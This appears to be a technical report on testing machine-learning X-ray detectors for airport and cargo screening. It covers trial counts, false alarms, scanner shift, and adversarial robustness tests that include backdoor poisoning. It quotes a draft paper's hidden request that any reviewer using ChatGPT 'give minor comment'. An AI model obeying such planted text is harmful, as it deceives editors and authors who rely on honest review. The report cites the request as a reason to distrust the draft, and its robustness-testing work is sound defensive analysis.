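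Fixing an error rate still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example above, a false alarm rate of 5% corresponds to a threshold of 1.645, where the likelihood ratio is about 1.55. That threshold is best only if a miss is as bad as 65,000 false alarms. An authority that considers that number absurdly low or high has a reason to move the threshold. Calculating this figure for an existing threshold is probably more useful than trying to agree on one from scratch, since officials can react to a concrete number.

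### How many trials support a claim

After choosing a threshold, the tester has to measure how many threat items the detector catches at that threshold. Every staged trial takes time, so the test should include only as many trials as are needed to support the claimed detection rate.

If a detector finds each item with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all n items in a test is pⁿ. When p is 90%, the chance of finding 29 out of 29 is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, and it is smaller for any lower detection rate. A tester who sees 29 alarms in 29 trials can therefore claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 trials the chance is 5.2%, just above the 5% limit for that claim.

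For a claimed detection rate p and a confidence level C, the test needs

pⁿ ≤ 1 − C, or n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln p

rounded up to a whole number. Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, derive this formula for equipment that detects contraband and dangerous substances. At 95% confidence and with no misses, it gives 29 trials for a claim of 90%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. A handy approximation is 3/(1 − p).

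A 95% confidence level means that a detector below the claimed rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a passing detector is good enough. If a laboratory tests mostly poor detectors, most of those that pass could be poor ones that passed by luck.

Raising the confidence level takes fairly few extra trials compared with raising the detection rate. Showing a detection rate of 90% takes 29 staged trials without a miss at 95% confidence, and 44 at 99% confidence. Showing a rate of 99.9% at 95% confidence takes 2,995. Gilliam and colleagues advise looking for another method of verification when the number of trials becomes impossibly large.

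The smallest test that can show a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence is 29 trials with no misses. A detector that truly finds 95% of items would usually fail this test, because it has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. To pass four times out of five, a detector would need a true detection rate of about 99.2%. A larger test can support the same claim while allowing some misses, such as one miss in 46 trials or two in 61.

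If a detector misses once in 29 trials, running one more to reach 29 detections out of 30 does not give nearly as strong a result as 29 out of 29. Gilliam and colleagues show that 29 out of 30 supports a detection rate above 90% with only 81% confidence, or above about 85% with 95% confidence. The tester also has to set the number of trials beforehand, because a tester who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will pass detectors more often than the stated confidence allows.

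The same formula gives an upper bound on the false alarm rate. If 299 harmless scans raise no alarm, the false alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Testers can run thousands of harmless scans, and they usually need to, because even a 1% false alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless scans.

### Independent trials and a fixed threshold

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of detection. Scanning one bag 299 times doesn't give independent trials, since the detector will probably give nearly the same score each time.

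A less obvious case is a test that scans 13 threat items 23 times each, in different bags. If all 299 scans raise an alarm and the scans are independent, the formula supports a detection rate of 99%. But if the detector either recognises a particular item in every bag or misses it in every bag, the test contains only 13 independent results, which support a rate of just 79%. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, so the test supports a claim somewhere between 79% and 99%. The tester can narrow this range by checking whether misses cluster on particular items, but only if the test produced some misses.

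Independent trials require a new item, bag and packing arrangement each time, drawn from the population that the claim is about. A shared scanner, packing team or day of testing can also link the results. The chance of detection also has to stay constant, so nobody should update the software or adjust the scanner during the test.

The tester has to fix the alarm threshold before the test. Suppose he runs 29 trials, looks at the scores and sets the threshold just below the lowest one. All 29 items now raise an alarm, but they would have done so with a useless detector too, so the test could not have failed. Only the false alarm rate would reveal a useless detector.

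If the tester commits beforehand to using the lowest of the 29 threat scores as the threshold, he can still claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The threshold would be too high only if all 29 scores fell among the top 90% of threat scores, and the chance of that is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. This argument fails if he also looks at the harmless scores and picks a threshold in a gap between the two groups. The gap may exist only in this sample, and the test would then understate both error rates.

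Keeping the best of several versions of a detector causes the same problem. If 20 versions each find exactly 90% of items, and each gets its own test of 29 trials, the chance that at least one gets a perfect result is 62%. The safest procedure is to choose the version and threshold on one set of scans, freeze both, and measure the detection and false alarm rates on scans that nobody has used before.

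### The price of catching evasive items

An adversary can change how a threat item appears in a scan but not what other people pack, so evasion lowers the scores of threat items and leaves the scores of harmless bags unchanged.

The detector described earlier has a mean score of 0 for harmless scans and 3 for scans with threat items. At a threshold of 1.645, its false alarm rate is 5%. The threshold is 1.355 standard deviations below the mean threat score, so the detection rate is 91%. If adversaries find a way to lower threat scores by 1, the threshold is only 0.355 standard deviations below the new mean, and the detection rate drops to 64%. To restore it to 91%, the operator has to lower the threshold by 1 as well, which raises the false alarm rate to 26%.

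| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate without evasion | Detection rate with evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 91% | 64% |
| 0.645 | 26% | 99% | 91% |

In a million scans the lower threshold produces about 260,000 false alarms instead of 50,000. Harmless travellers bear most of that burden every day, including days when no adversary turns up. The area under the ROC curve falls only from 0.98 to 0.92, which would look like a mild loss in a research paper.

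An operator who followed the expected-cost rule would accept part of the loss. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms and every adversary uses the trick, the best threshold moves from 1.5 to 1.0, giving a detection rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%. If only some adversaries know the trick, the best threshold depends on how many do, which is also unknown.

The example also favors the operator, because the trick lowers every score by the same modest amount. Suppose instead that it lowers the scores of a third of the items by 3 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average drop is still 1, and at a threshold of 1.645 the detection rate is 62%, much as before. But the affected items now score like harmless luggage, so to get back to 91%, the operator would have to accept alarms on about 74% of harmless scans. Lowering the threshold works only when evasive items still score higher than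 most harmless ones, so a tester should report how scores change for individual items as well as on average.

Real scores may not follow a normal distribution either. The false alarm rate at a high threshold depends on how many harmless scans get unusually high scores, and there may be far more of these than a normal curve predicts. The percentages in the table illustrate the trade-off, and an operator would have to measure the actual ones.

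Scurich and colleagues examine making decisions less predictable as another response to adversaries. The TSA chooses passengers for lighter screening partly at random, so nobody can be sure of getting it. Randomness adds errors because it sometimes overrides a correct score. In the researchers' model, with score distributions three standard deviations apart, the two error rates averaged 0.07 at the best fixed threshold. A moderate amount of randomness raised that average to 0.13, and somewhat more raised it to 0.22. The researchers had no data on how many attackers the uncertainty would deter.

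An airport could create some of the same uncertainty more safely by keeping its threshold and also searching a random sample of bags that raised no alarm. This adds searches but never releases a bag the detector has flagged.

### Averages and the weakest class

A single detection rate usually covers several classes of threat item. Suppose a test gives equal weight to ten classes, and the detector finds 99% of the items in nine of them but only 60% in the tenth, for an average of 95.1%. A smuggler who knows about the weak class and can achieve their aim with an item from it faces a detection rate of 60%. If half of all smugglers use the weak class for this reason and the rest choose a class at random, the detector will catch about 78% of smuggled items.

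The average also depends on how many trials the tester gives each class. If the weak class made up only 1% of the trials, the average would be 98.6%, although the detector would be the same. Weighting the classes by how often officers find them doesn't solve the problem, because an adversary who learns of a weakness will change those frequencies.

A weakness this large is easy to find when testers examine the class separately. In ten trials with items from the weak class, the detector would have a 99.4% chance of missing at least one item and would miss four on average. Pooling the results can hide those misses. In a test with ten trials per class, the detector would miss about five items out of 100, and a report that gave only the total would show a respectable detection rate of about 95%.

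Showing that no class is weak takes more trials. Testing ten classes for a detection rate of at least 90%, with 29 trials each and no misses allowed, takes 290 trials. If the detector passes, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that all ten classes meet that rate, because a detector with a true rate below 90% in any class would find all 29 of that class's items less than 5% of the time. But a detector that finds 99% of items in every class would also pass only about 5% of the time. Running 61 trials per class and allowing two misses in each raises that detector's chance of passing to 79%, but requires 610 staged trials.

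Dividing the classes further would reveal narrower weaknesses, such as missing one model of an item or one way of packing it, but it would also require many more trials. With 100 subclasses, the 61-trial version of the test would need 6,100 staged scans. At that point, searching deliberately for weak spots makes more sense than sampling every subclass equally.

### Two studies of false alarms in cargo

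Henderson analysed stream-of-commerce scans of 122,500 containers that entered a European port by rail. About half were twenty feet long and half were forty, and roughly a fifth were empty. He modelled how several kinds of nuclear and radiological threat would appear in such scans, then used a fixed rule about appearance, not a learned classifier, to count the containers whose scans showed something similar.

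Henderson assumed that none of the containers held a real threat, so he counted every match as a false alarm. For the larger classes of target, the false alarm rate was about 2% or less. Some of these false alarms came from pieces of the container frame that the software had failed to remove from the image, and Henderson thinks dealing with them could bring the rate below 1%.

The study used so many scans that chance has little effect on the result. If the containers were independent draws, a measured rate of 2% would be accurate to within about 0.1 percentage points. The study also assumed that no threats were present, but a few real ones could only make the true number of false alarms slightly lower than the count. The result is therefore a good upper limit on false alarms, but only for that traffic. Henderson says that other ports may handle more goods resembling the targets.

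The limit also leaves out scans that the method could not use. Henderson excluded about 3.1% of the available images because the container had the wrong dimensions or the data looked anomalous. A port could not ignore those containers. If it treated each one as an alarm, the share flagged would rise from 2% to about 5%.

The study cannot put a lower limit on the detection rate, because no real target went through the scanner. Henderson's claims about detection depend on his model, which he checked against features of the containers but not against scans of the targets. The study also cannot put a limit on how common such threats are, because he assumed they were absent.

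Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using deep learning*, tested a learned detector on real images of cars hidden in cargo. Criminals ship undeclared cars to evade taxes or move stolen vehicles. The researchers had 79 images containing 192 cars, and used separate sets of 10,000 harmless images to train, adjust and test the detector. They wanted very few false alarms because operators who see too many may start to ignore the software.

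With so few car images, the researchers used leave-one-out testing. They trained the detector on 78 of the images, scored the remaining one, and repeated this until every image had been left out once. They then set the threshold as high as possible while still catching all 79. At that threshold, the best of six methods raised 22 false alarms on 10,000 harmless test images. That is a rate of 0.22%, and puts the false alarm rate below about 0.31% with 95% confidence. The true rate may be slightly higher than the measured one because the researchers picked the best method by its score on the test images. Most of the false alarms came from other vehicles, such as motorbikes and vans, and without them the rate was 0.08%.

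The detection rate is 100% because the researchers set the threshold at the lowest car score. The earlier argument about such thresholds therefore still applies, and 79 independent images would support a detection rate of at least 96%. Jaccard and colleagues get the same lower limit by adding one imaginary miss to their results.

That 96% is an average over very different images. Some show a car alone in a small container, and others show cars partly or completely hidden behind other goods. If 20 of the 79 showed hidden cars, finding all 20 would support only a claim that the detector finds at least 86% of cars hidden that way. All the images also came from a single scanner, and the researchers say they do not know how well the detector would work on others.

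The two studies may not be independent. Henderson got his images with the help of two of the researchers who developed the car detector, and he says earlier work on detecting vehicles had used the same collection. If both false alarm rates come from the same rail traffic, a second port would still need to measure its own rate.

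## Experiments with new scanners, clutter and harmless lookalikes

Researchers have tested detectors on scans from unfamiliar scanners, on crowded bags and on harmless objects that look like weapons. These experiments measure tolerance of distribution shift, not resistance to an adversary, because nobody adjusts the contents of a bag to beat the detector. All of them use scans of baggage, not cargo or vehicles. Most report average precision, which cannot be converted into a detection rate.

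### What average precision measures

Testers score an object detector by comparing the boxes it draws with the boxes people drew when labelling the scans. They divide the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. The detector's box counts as correct if it has the right class and this ratio reaches a minimum, often 0.5. Precision here is the share of the detector's boxes, not alarms, that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled items that it found.

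Lowering the score threshold adds boxes, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls. If p(r) is the precision at recall r, the average precision for one class is

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

and mean average precision is the average over all classes. Cani and colleagues, who compared ten detectors on six public datasets, also report a stricter version that averages the results for minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

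Because the integral covers every threshold, very different detectors can have the same average precision. Suppose a test contains 100 items, one per scan. Detector A finds 80 of them with no false boxes but misses the other 20 at every threshold. Detector B finds all 100, but at every threshold one in five of its boxes is false. Both have an average precision of 0.80. An operator who can accept 25 false boxes gets a detection rate of 100% from B and 80% from A, while one who can accept none has to use A.

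A 2019 Durham University study by Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues, *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports two detectors that both reached a mean average precision of 0.86 on the same dataset. At the settings the researchers used to count errors, one found 100% of the threat items with a false alarm rate of 0.36%, while the other found 83% with a false alarm rate of 0.18%.

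Average precision also falls as listed items become rarer. *SIXray* (2019), which introduced the dataset of that name, describes subsets with about 10, 100 and 1,000 harmless scans for every scan with a listed item. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, drawing one box per alarm, would have a precision of 90% on the first subset, 47% on the second and 8% on the third.

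Many experiments include no harmless scans. *STING-BEE* (Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) lists the contents of 14 datasets, including four of the six that Cani and colleagues used (OPIXray, HiXray, EDS and CLCXray), and these four contain no harmless scans. Every false box in them was therefore in a scan that also contained a labelled item, so researchers cannot calculate a false alarm rate from these datasets.

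### Moving a detector to another scanner

Gaus and colleagues trained detectors on scans from one manufacturer's machine and tested them on scans from another's. One dataset contained scans of cabin bags that the Durham group had packed and put through a Smiths Detection machine. The other was a part of SIXray containing scans made in metro stations on a Nuctech machine. The table gives the mean average precision for firearms and knives.

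| Type of detector | Durham scans, trained on Durham | Durham scans, trained on SIXray | SIXray scans, trained on SIXray | SIXray scans, trained on Durham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| RetinaNet | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

To see the effect of an unfamiliar scanner, a tester should keep the test scans fixed and change the training scans, because one set of scans may be harder than another. In this comparison, five of the six scores fell by 0.01 to 0.06, and one rose by 0.03. The researchers saw this as strong generalisation, and for 2019 it was encouraging. Their abstract gives a mean average precision of 0.87 across scanners, although the best detector's two results were 0.85 and 0.91. It also gives 0.94 for firearms alone, which comes from the better of those two results.

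The rise is odd because a detector trained on SIXray scans did better on the Durham scans than one trained on Durham's own. The detector trained at Durham had a third class to learn (parts of firearms), and the SIXray scans came from ordinary traffic and may have been better training material. The scanner, the place and the way of collecting scans all changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

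Scores are much lower on EDS, the dataset of ten everyday object classes scanned on three machines. In *ALDI-ray*, Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) trained detectors on one scanner and tested them on another, for all six possible pairings. They also tried training with unlabelled scans from the new scanner. One copy of the detector, the teacher, makes predictions on those scans, and a second copy learns to reproduce those predictions on altered versions of the same scans.

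| Network | Unlabelled scans from the new scanner | Mean average precision over six pairings |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an older design | No | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 0.56 |
| Feature pyramid, which combines several image scales | Yes | 0.68 |
| Transformer, which relates distant parts of an image | Yes | 0.73 |

Cani and colleagues tested ten detectors, most of them newer, on the same six pairings without using unlabelled scans. The detectors' average scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.65, and a transformer scored highest.

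Neither study includes the score of a detector trained and tested on the same scanner, which is needed to measure any drop on a new one. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the shortfall in a score of 0.40 comes from the new scanner and how much from the difficulty of the objects. The average also combines very different class scores. Without unlabelled scans, the older network scored 0.17 on its weakest class and 0.87 on its strongest.

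### Architecture, training data or scanner

In Heidari and colleagues' results, adding unlabelled scans raised the average score by 0.16, and replacing the old network with a transformer raised it by another 0.16. The choice of scanners mattered about as much as either change, with the transformer scoring 0.62 on the worst pairing of scanners and 0.79 on the best.

Those numbers do not fully separate the three effects. The method that uses unlabelled scans also changes how the detector trains on its original scans, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement. Networks usually start from weights learned on photographs, and Cani and colleagues used different photograph collections for different networks. Some of the transformers' advantage could therefore come from their earlier training.

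Object size may explain part of the scanner effect. All four versions in the table scored lowest when trained on the first scanner and tested on the second. Cani and colleagues counted 73% of the items in the first scanner's images as large (more than 96 by 96 pixels in area), compared with 29% in the second's, and all ten detectors did better on larger objects. The difference in size could come from the scanners' resolution or from what the team packed.

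Architecture seems to matter most when the scanner changes. The ten detectors' average scores differed by up to 0.24 on EDS, but by only 0.08 on SIXray, where training and test scans came from the same collection. Even a successful new design tends to add little when the source of the scans stays the same. *DERA* (Michael, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) added a component that helps a detector follow the edges of objects, which raised average precision by 0.016 to 0.031 on three datasets.

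The evidence therefore doesn't point to a single cause. On a familiar scanner, architecture probably matters less than the difficulty of the scans. On a new scanner, architecture and training data seem to matter about equally. An operator who has already bought a detector can rarely change its architecture but can easily collect unlabelled scans, so collecting them is a sensible first remedy.

A better experiment would run the same bags through both scanners, then train one detector on the old machine's scans and an identical detector on the new machine's scans. The difference between their scores on the new machine's scans would measure the drop in performance caused by changing scanners. Repeating this with a second architecture would show whether the drop depends on the detector's design.

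In *CRaFT-XDet*, a draft paper, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) claim to have built a detector that transfers well without any adaptation. In training, they penalised the detector for relying on features that work in some "scanner environments" but not in others. They had no record of which scanner produced which scan, so they grouped the images by the appearance of the background and treated each group as a scanner. They also prove a theorem about this kind of training, but it assumes an unlimited number of environments, and they used five.

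The detector was trained on SIXray and reached a mean average precision of 0.94 there, 0.89 on OPIXray and 0.82 on HiXray. By a stricter measure, its score fell from 0.80 on SIXray to 0.42 on OPIXray and 0.50 on HiXray. The draft attributes these larger falls to differences between scanners. But the ten detectors that Cani and colleagues trained on OPIXray itself scored only 0.34 to 0.43 on it by the stricter measure, so 0.42 is a normal score for that dataset. The stricter measure also penalises loosely fitting boxes, but a loose fit matters little at a checkpoint where any high-scoring box raises an alarm.

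There are more serious reasons to doubt the draft. SIXray's classes are guns, knives and four kinds of tool, while HiXray's are everyday objects such as laptops and phones. The two lists don't overlap, so it is hard to see how a detector trained only on the first could score 0.82 on the second. The draft also gives SIXray results for classes that the dataset doesn't contain, such as handcuffs, and doesn't run the same transfer test on an ordinary detector. It also contains a stray request that any reviewer who uploads the paper to ChatGPT "give minor comment". A tester should not rely on these results unless someone else reproduces them.

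### Crowded bags and hidden items

The OPIXray dataset can be used to measure how overlap between objects affects detection. Security inspectors at an airport staged its 8,885 scans, which contain various blades. The test set has 1,776 of these scans, divided into three levels of overlap. Cani and colleagues trained their ten detectors on the rest. Mean average precision was 0.01 to 0.05 lower at the highest level of overlap than at the lowest, depending on the detector. This loss is small, but the training scans came from the same staging exercise, so the detectors had already learned from similar clutter.

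Cani and colleagues added a component developed for earlier detectors to a newer one. The component was designed for overlapping objects, but at the highest level of overlap it lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.77. Two other components designed for X-ray images also lowered the average score over the six datasets. Cani and colleagues suspect that the components fit badly with the newer design. Whatever the cause, a claim that a component makes detectors robust needs to be retested whenever the rest of the detector changes.

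PIDray resembles smuggling more closely because some of its items were deliberately hidden. Its test scans include an easy set, with one prohibited item per scan, and a set with hidden items. All ten detectors scored lower on the hidden set, by 0.11 to 0.20. Some overall PIDray scores differ by up to 0.06 between two of the study's tables, so the exact figures are uncertain, but even the smallest drop is larger than that discrepancy.

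The detectors that coped best with one kind of change did not always cope best with another. The transformer did best on new scanners, scoring 0.65 against 0.55 for a conventional detector, and its score fell the least when items overlapped. On hidden items, however, it scored 0.74 and the conventional detector scored 0.80.

### Harmless objects that look like weapons

Gaus and colleagues also built harmless metal objects that look like firearms in X-ray images. They scanned 200 bags containing these objects and 200 containing real threat items. They call the lookalikes "adversarial", but the objects can only cause false alarms, so the test does not show whether anyone could hide a threat item from the detector.

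False alarm rates were below 0.4% in the earlier tests but ranged from 5% to 21% on the lookalikes. The abstract highlights the 5% rate (10 false alarms in 200 scans), but the detector that achieved it found only 40.5% of the real threat items. The detector with the best overall accuracy raised false alarms on 11.5% of the lookalikes and found 81% of the threat items.

The group made these scans on a third scanner and included no ordinary harmless bags, so some of the false alarms might have occurred without the lookalikes. A control set of ordinary bags from the same machine would have shown whether they did.

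The fall in detection rates may be the more important finding. The most accurate detector found 99.9% of threat items on the scanner it was trained on, and a similar one trained on SIXray found 100%. On the third scanner, they found 81% and 63.5%. The lookalikes were in other bags, so they cannot have caused these misses. The change of scanner or bags is a more likely cause, although the detectors trained on SIXray had not learned to find firearm parts, and the researchers may have counted some poorly fitting boxes as misses. Even so, falls this large suggest that the small changes in average precision between the first two scanners do not guarantee that detection rates will hold up on a third.

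The effect of lookalikes at a checkpoint depends on how often people carry them. If one bag in 1,000 contained a lookalike, a false alarm rate of 11.5% on those bags would add only about 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. False alarms would increase if someone sent lookalikes through to waste officers' time, or if a common household object also triggered them.

### What a drop says about an adversary

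A large drop in performance under ordinary changes, such as new scanners and crowded bags, counts against deployment even without an adversary, because these changes will occur in routine use. When the drop is in average precision, the operator should measure the detection and false alarm rates at the intended alarm threshold, using scans from the scanner to be deployed. Retraining may solve the problem, but the operator then has to measure both rates again.

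Ordinary changes can also set an upper limit on the robust detection rate. Suppose a detector finds 90% of threat items in normally packed bags and 70% in crowded ones, and the threat model lets the adversary choose between the two. The robust detection rate is then at most 70%. If the detector misses different items in normal bags than in crowded ones, with no overlap, the rate is only 60%. Giving the adversary more options can lower the rate but never raise it. So when an ordinary change causes only a small drop in detection, the upper limit stays high, but the true rate could be far below it.

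This limit applies only to changes the adversary can make. People choose how to pack a bag but usually not which scanner checks it, so a poor result on one machine is not evidence about evasion at a checkpoint that uses another.

Training a detector on enough ordinary variety may already cover most realistic attempts at concealment. Few smugglers can study the detector, and an item hidden in a hurry may look much like one that ended up under other things by chance. The PIDray results partly support this view, since the best detectors still scored about 0.80 on deliberately hidden items, so hiding an item does not by itself defeat them.

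But in the same results, deliberately hiding items in PIDray lowers detector scores by 0.11 to 0.20, several times the drop from heavy overlap in OPIXray. The two datasets contain different items, so the comparison is rough. A cleaner test would leave deliberately hidden items out of training and then measure how many the detector finds. The people who hid the PIDray items were also not trying to beat these particular detectors, whereas an adversary in an adaptive test would be.

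Threat items are so rare in ordinary traffic that a million scans may show a detector a wide variety of harmless belongings but only a few ways of packing a weapon. Training on more of this traffic would probably reduce false alarms, but the detector would learn little about concealment.

The reply is more convincing as a claim about the average smuggler. But if the detector finds 80% of improvised items and half of all smugglers copy an arrangement that always gets through, the overall detection rate is 40%. A test with ordinary variation would still give 80%.

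## Tests that simulate a deliberate adversary

To find weaknesses that smugglers could exploit, testers have to search for them as a smuggler would. They first state the threat model, define which changes are physically possible, and fix the detector version and alarm threshold. They do this before testing because choosing the allowed changes after seeing which ones work would let them produce almost any detection rate. The tests that follow are adaptive, meaning that the simulated adversary takes account of the detector and its defences. Testers then compare the results with those from random changes of the same size, repeat the test on fresh items, and report the uncertainty.

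### Stating the threat model

The usual vocabulary comes from NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy by the US government's standards institute. It classifies attacks by the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An adversary can have three kinds of goal. An integrity violation makes the detector give the answer the adversary wants, which for a smuggler means no alarm. An availability breakdown disrupts the service, for example by causing so many false alarms that the queue stops moving. A privacy compromise extracts information about the detector or its training scans, which a smuggler could use to prepare. The robust detection rate measures resistance only to integrity violations, so a detector could score well on it and still be vulnerable to attacks that disrupt screening with false alarms.

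A white-box adversary knows everything about the detector, including its design and training data. A black-box adversary knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and see the results. A gray-box adversary has partial knowledge and might know the design but not the learned parameters. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and recommends white-box tests mainly for measuring the worst case.

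A traveller trying to evade a detector has close to black-box access. He learns at most whether staff pulled his bag aside, and a failed attempt may end in arrest. But the same software may run at many airports for years, and one leaked copy would give an adversary white-box knowledge of the detector at all of them. Both cases are therefore worth testing. If a detector finds 90% of threat items in the black-box test and 40% in the white-box test, its security depends heavily on no adversary obtaining a copy.

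The taxonomy lists six capabilities, and different people around a checkpoint might have each of them.

| Capability | Who might have it in screening |
|---|---|
| Control of the data the detector processes in use | Anyone who packs a bag, within physical limits; an intruder in the scanner's network, with far fewer limits |
| Query access | A traveller, one bag at a time; the holder of a copy of the software, as often as he likes |
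| Control of training data | A supplier of scans, or a regular shipper whose scans the operator keeps for retraining |
| Control of labels, which the taxonomy lists as a limit on adversaries who lack it | A labelling contractor |
| Control of the model | A supplier of pretrained networks or updates |
| Control of source code | A developer, or the supplier of a software library |

Attacks on training data, which NIST calls poisoning, need their own test. In targeted poisoning, the adversary plants training examples that make the detector misclassify a few chosen cases. In backdoor poisoning, the adversary trains the detector to respond to a particular pattern, then adds that pattern to the scans it is meant to misclassify. Some poisoning works even if the adversary has no control over the labels.

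An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the test scans don't contain the pattern that triggers it. Even a 99% detection rate on those scans is no evidence that the detector has no backdoor. A tester can plant a harmless pattern in a copy of the training data, retrain the detector on that copy, and see how many planted scans it takes to change the result and whether the operator's checks detect them.

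Even without a planned attack, an operator who retrains the detector on their own traffic and labels every scan that raised no alarm as harmless would train it to ignore the threats it already misses.

### Image files or real objects

The tester next defines the set of changes the adversary can make. A traveller can change a bag's contents in any way that keeps the threat item usable and the bag acceptable to the airline. A shipper must also keep the shipment looking consistent with the manifest.

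Physics rules out many images that a computer could produce. Leaving scatter aside, adding an object to a bag can only reduce the radiation that reaches a sensor. The two readings of a dual-energy scanner must change together in a way that some real material would cause, and two views of a bag must show the same arrangement of objects. A test that ignores these constraints may report weaknesses that no one could exploit by packing a bag.

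In a file test, the tester alters recorded images and feeds them to the detector. This is cheap and exactly repeatable. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on detectors trained on ordinary photographs. Three of the attacks took 17 to 84 seconds per image on one graphics card, so altering 200 images would take about one to five hours.

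File tests simulate an adversary who can reach the data path between the scanner and the detector. A traveller can't do that. A network intruder might, but he might also be able to replace the whole image or suppress the alarm, and making the detector more robust would prevent neither. Against an intruder, network security therefore matters more than the result of a file test.

In an object test, the tester packs real items and runs them through a real scanner, so the result includes everything the scanner does to the image. Object tests are slow. Testing 200 items unaltered and then with each of five changes takes 1,200 scans, or 100 hours at five minutes per scan. They are also hard to repeat exactly. Winter and colleagues left physical attacks out of their benchmark because the results depend on conditions such as lighting and camera angle. A scanner supplies its own radiation from a fixed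 position, which removes some of that variation, but two people following the same packing instructions will still produce slightly different bags.

In 2023, Liu, Guo and colleagues reported in *X-Adv* that physical objects can degrade the performance of X-ray detectors. Hossain and colleagues cite that finding in their 2026 draft and list adversarial changes among detectors' remaining weaknesses. Their citation does not replicate the finding, and operators would need to test their own scanners and software to know how far it applies.

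Changes to an image file that fool a detector may stop working after ordinary image processing. Winter and colleagues tested one attack that reduced a detector's mean average precision from 0.80 on unaltered images to 0.13. When they resized the altered images to their original dimensions, the score rose to 0.67. Testing on altered files can therefore exaggerate a weakness. It can also miss one, because small pixel changes don't reproduce the large changes caused by moving an object.

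A sensible compromise is to search for attacks on a computer, using a model of the scanner that allows only physically possible changes, and then pack and scan the most promising ones. If the real and simulated scans get similar scores, the tester can give some weight to the remaining simulated results. Otherwise, the tester should rely on the real scans alone.

### Deciding what counts as a miss

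Before the search begins, the tester freezes the software, scanner settings and alarm threshold. To compare two detectors, the tester should set each threshold to give the same false alarm rate on a separate set of harmless scans, because a score of 0.7 may mean different things in each detector. *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a study of software that finds malicious code packages, similarly reports detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate on both normal and adversarial test sets.

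The tester also has to define a miss, which is harder for an object detector than for a classifier that gives one answer per image and is either right or wrong. Winter and colleagues explain that an attack on an object detector can make an object vanish, give it the wrong class, shift its box or create objects that don't exist.

Researchers define a successful attack differently depending on which error they are trying to cause. In one study that Winter and colleagues reviewed, an attack succeeded if the detector gave an object the attacker's chosen label and the detector's box overlapped the object by more than 0.3. In another, a detection counted as correct only if the overlap exceeded 0.5 and the score passed a threshold that varied between detectors. Two attacks with a reported success rate of 60% may therefore have had quite different effects on the detector.

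Winter and colleagues distinguish failing to find an object from giving it the wrong label. They calculate average precision with all classes merged, which shows whether the detector still finds objects, and the share of objects that it both finds and labels correctly. An attack designed to change labels reduced the first measure from 80% to 64% and the second from 86% to 42% on the YOLOv3 detector. The detector still found many of the objects but mislabeled them.

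Neither measure is a detection rate in the screening sense. If a detector labels a gun as a knife, the scan still raises an alarm, but if it labels the gun as an umbrella, the scan may not. Testers should therefore check whether any prohibited class scores above the threshold. The benchmark contains no attack designed to make objects vanish, because the researchers found no recent one with available code. Such attacks matter most in screening, so the benchmark's methods are more useful than its scores.

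Experts may also disagree about the right answer. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) that radiologists often read the same image differently, so they may disagree about whether a diagnosis is wrong. In a staged screening test, the packing list shows what is in the bag, but experts may still disagree about whether an altered object counts as a threat item.

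Suppose a detector finds 170 of 200 altered items, and the experts disagree about 10 of the 200. Excluding those 10 gives a detection rate of 84% if the detector found them all and 89% if it missed them all. The experts should settle such cases before they see the scores. If they can't, the tester should report both figures.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Ghamizi and colleagues note that confusing two diseases is less serious when their treatments are similar. They propose a risk measure that penalises a model for predicting diseases that rarely occur alongside the original diagnosis. This is an imperfect measure of harm, since diseases that rarely occur together may still need the same treatment. In screening, the authority could instead state how serious it would be to miss each class of item, and the tester could report a robust detection rate for each class.

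### Searching for the worst case

For threat item i and change c, let Sᵢ(c) be the highest score that the detector gives to any prohibited class anywhere in the scan. If C is the set of allowed changes, including no change at all, and t is the threshold, the item counts towards the robust detection rate only if

min Sᵢ(c) > t, taking the minimum over every c in C

When C is large, nobody can try every change, so the tester has to search. A tester with white-box access to a detector in a file test can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. He moves the image a small step in the direction that lowers the score, returns it to the allowed set if the step took it outside, and repeats. A tester with black-box access tries changes, observes the results and concentrates on the most promising ones. Either search may miss the worst change, so the measured rate is an upper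 limit on the true rate for those items. Only a mathematical proof can guarantee that no allowed change would succeed.

An adaptive search has to target the detector and all its defences together. If one program cleans up the image before the detector scores it, the search must find changes that survive the cleaning. If another program flags suspicious images, the changes must also avoid being flagged. A test that develops the attack against the detector alone and adds the defences afterwards shows only whether they stop an adversary who doesn't know about them.

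The control test uses random changes of the same size as those the search found. Suppose a detector finds 95% of unaltered items, 94% after a random change and 85% after a change chosen by the search. Nearly all of the loss then comes from choosing the change deliberately. If random changes instead reduced the rate to 86%, the detector would be fragile under any change, and the operator should expect more missed items even without an adversary.

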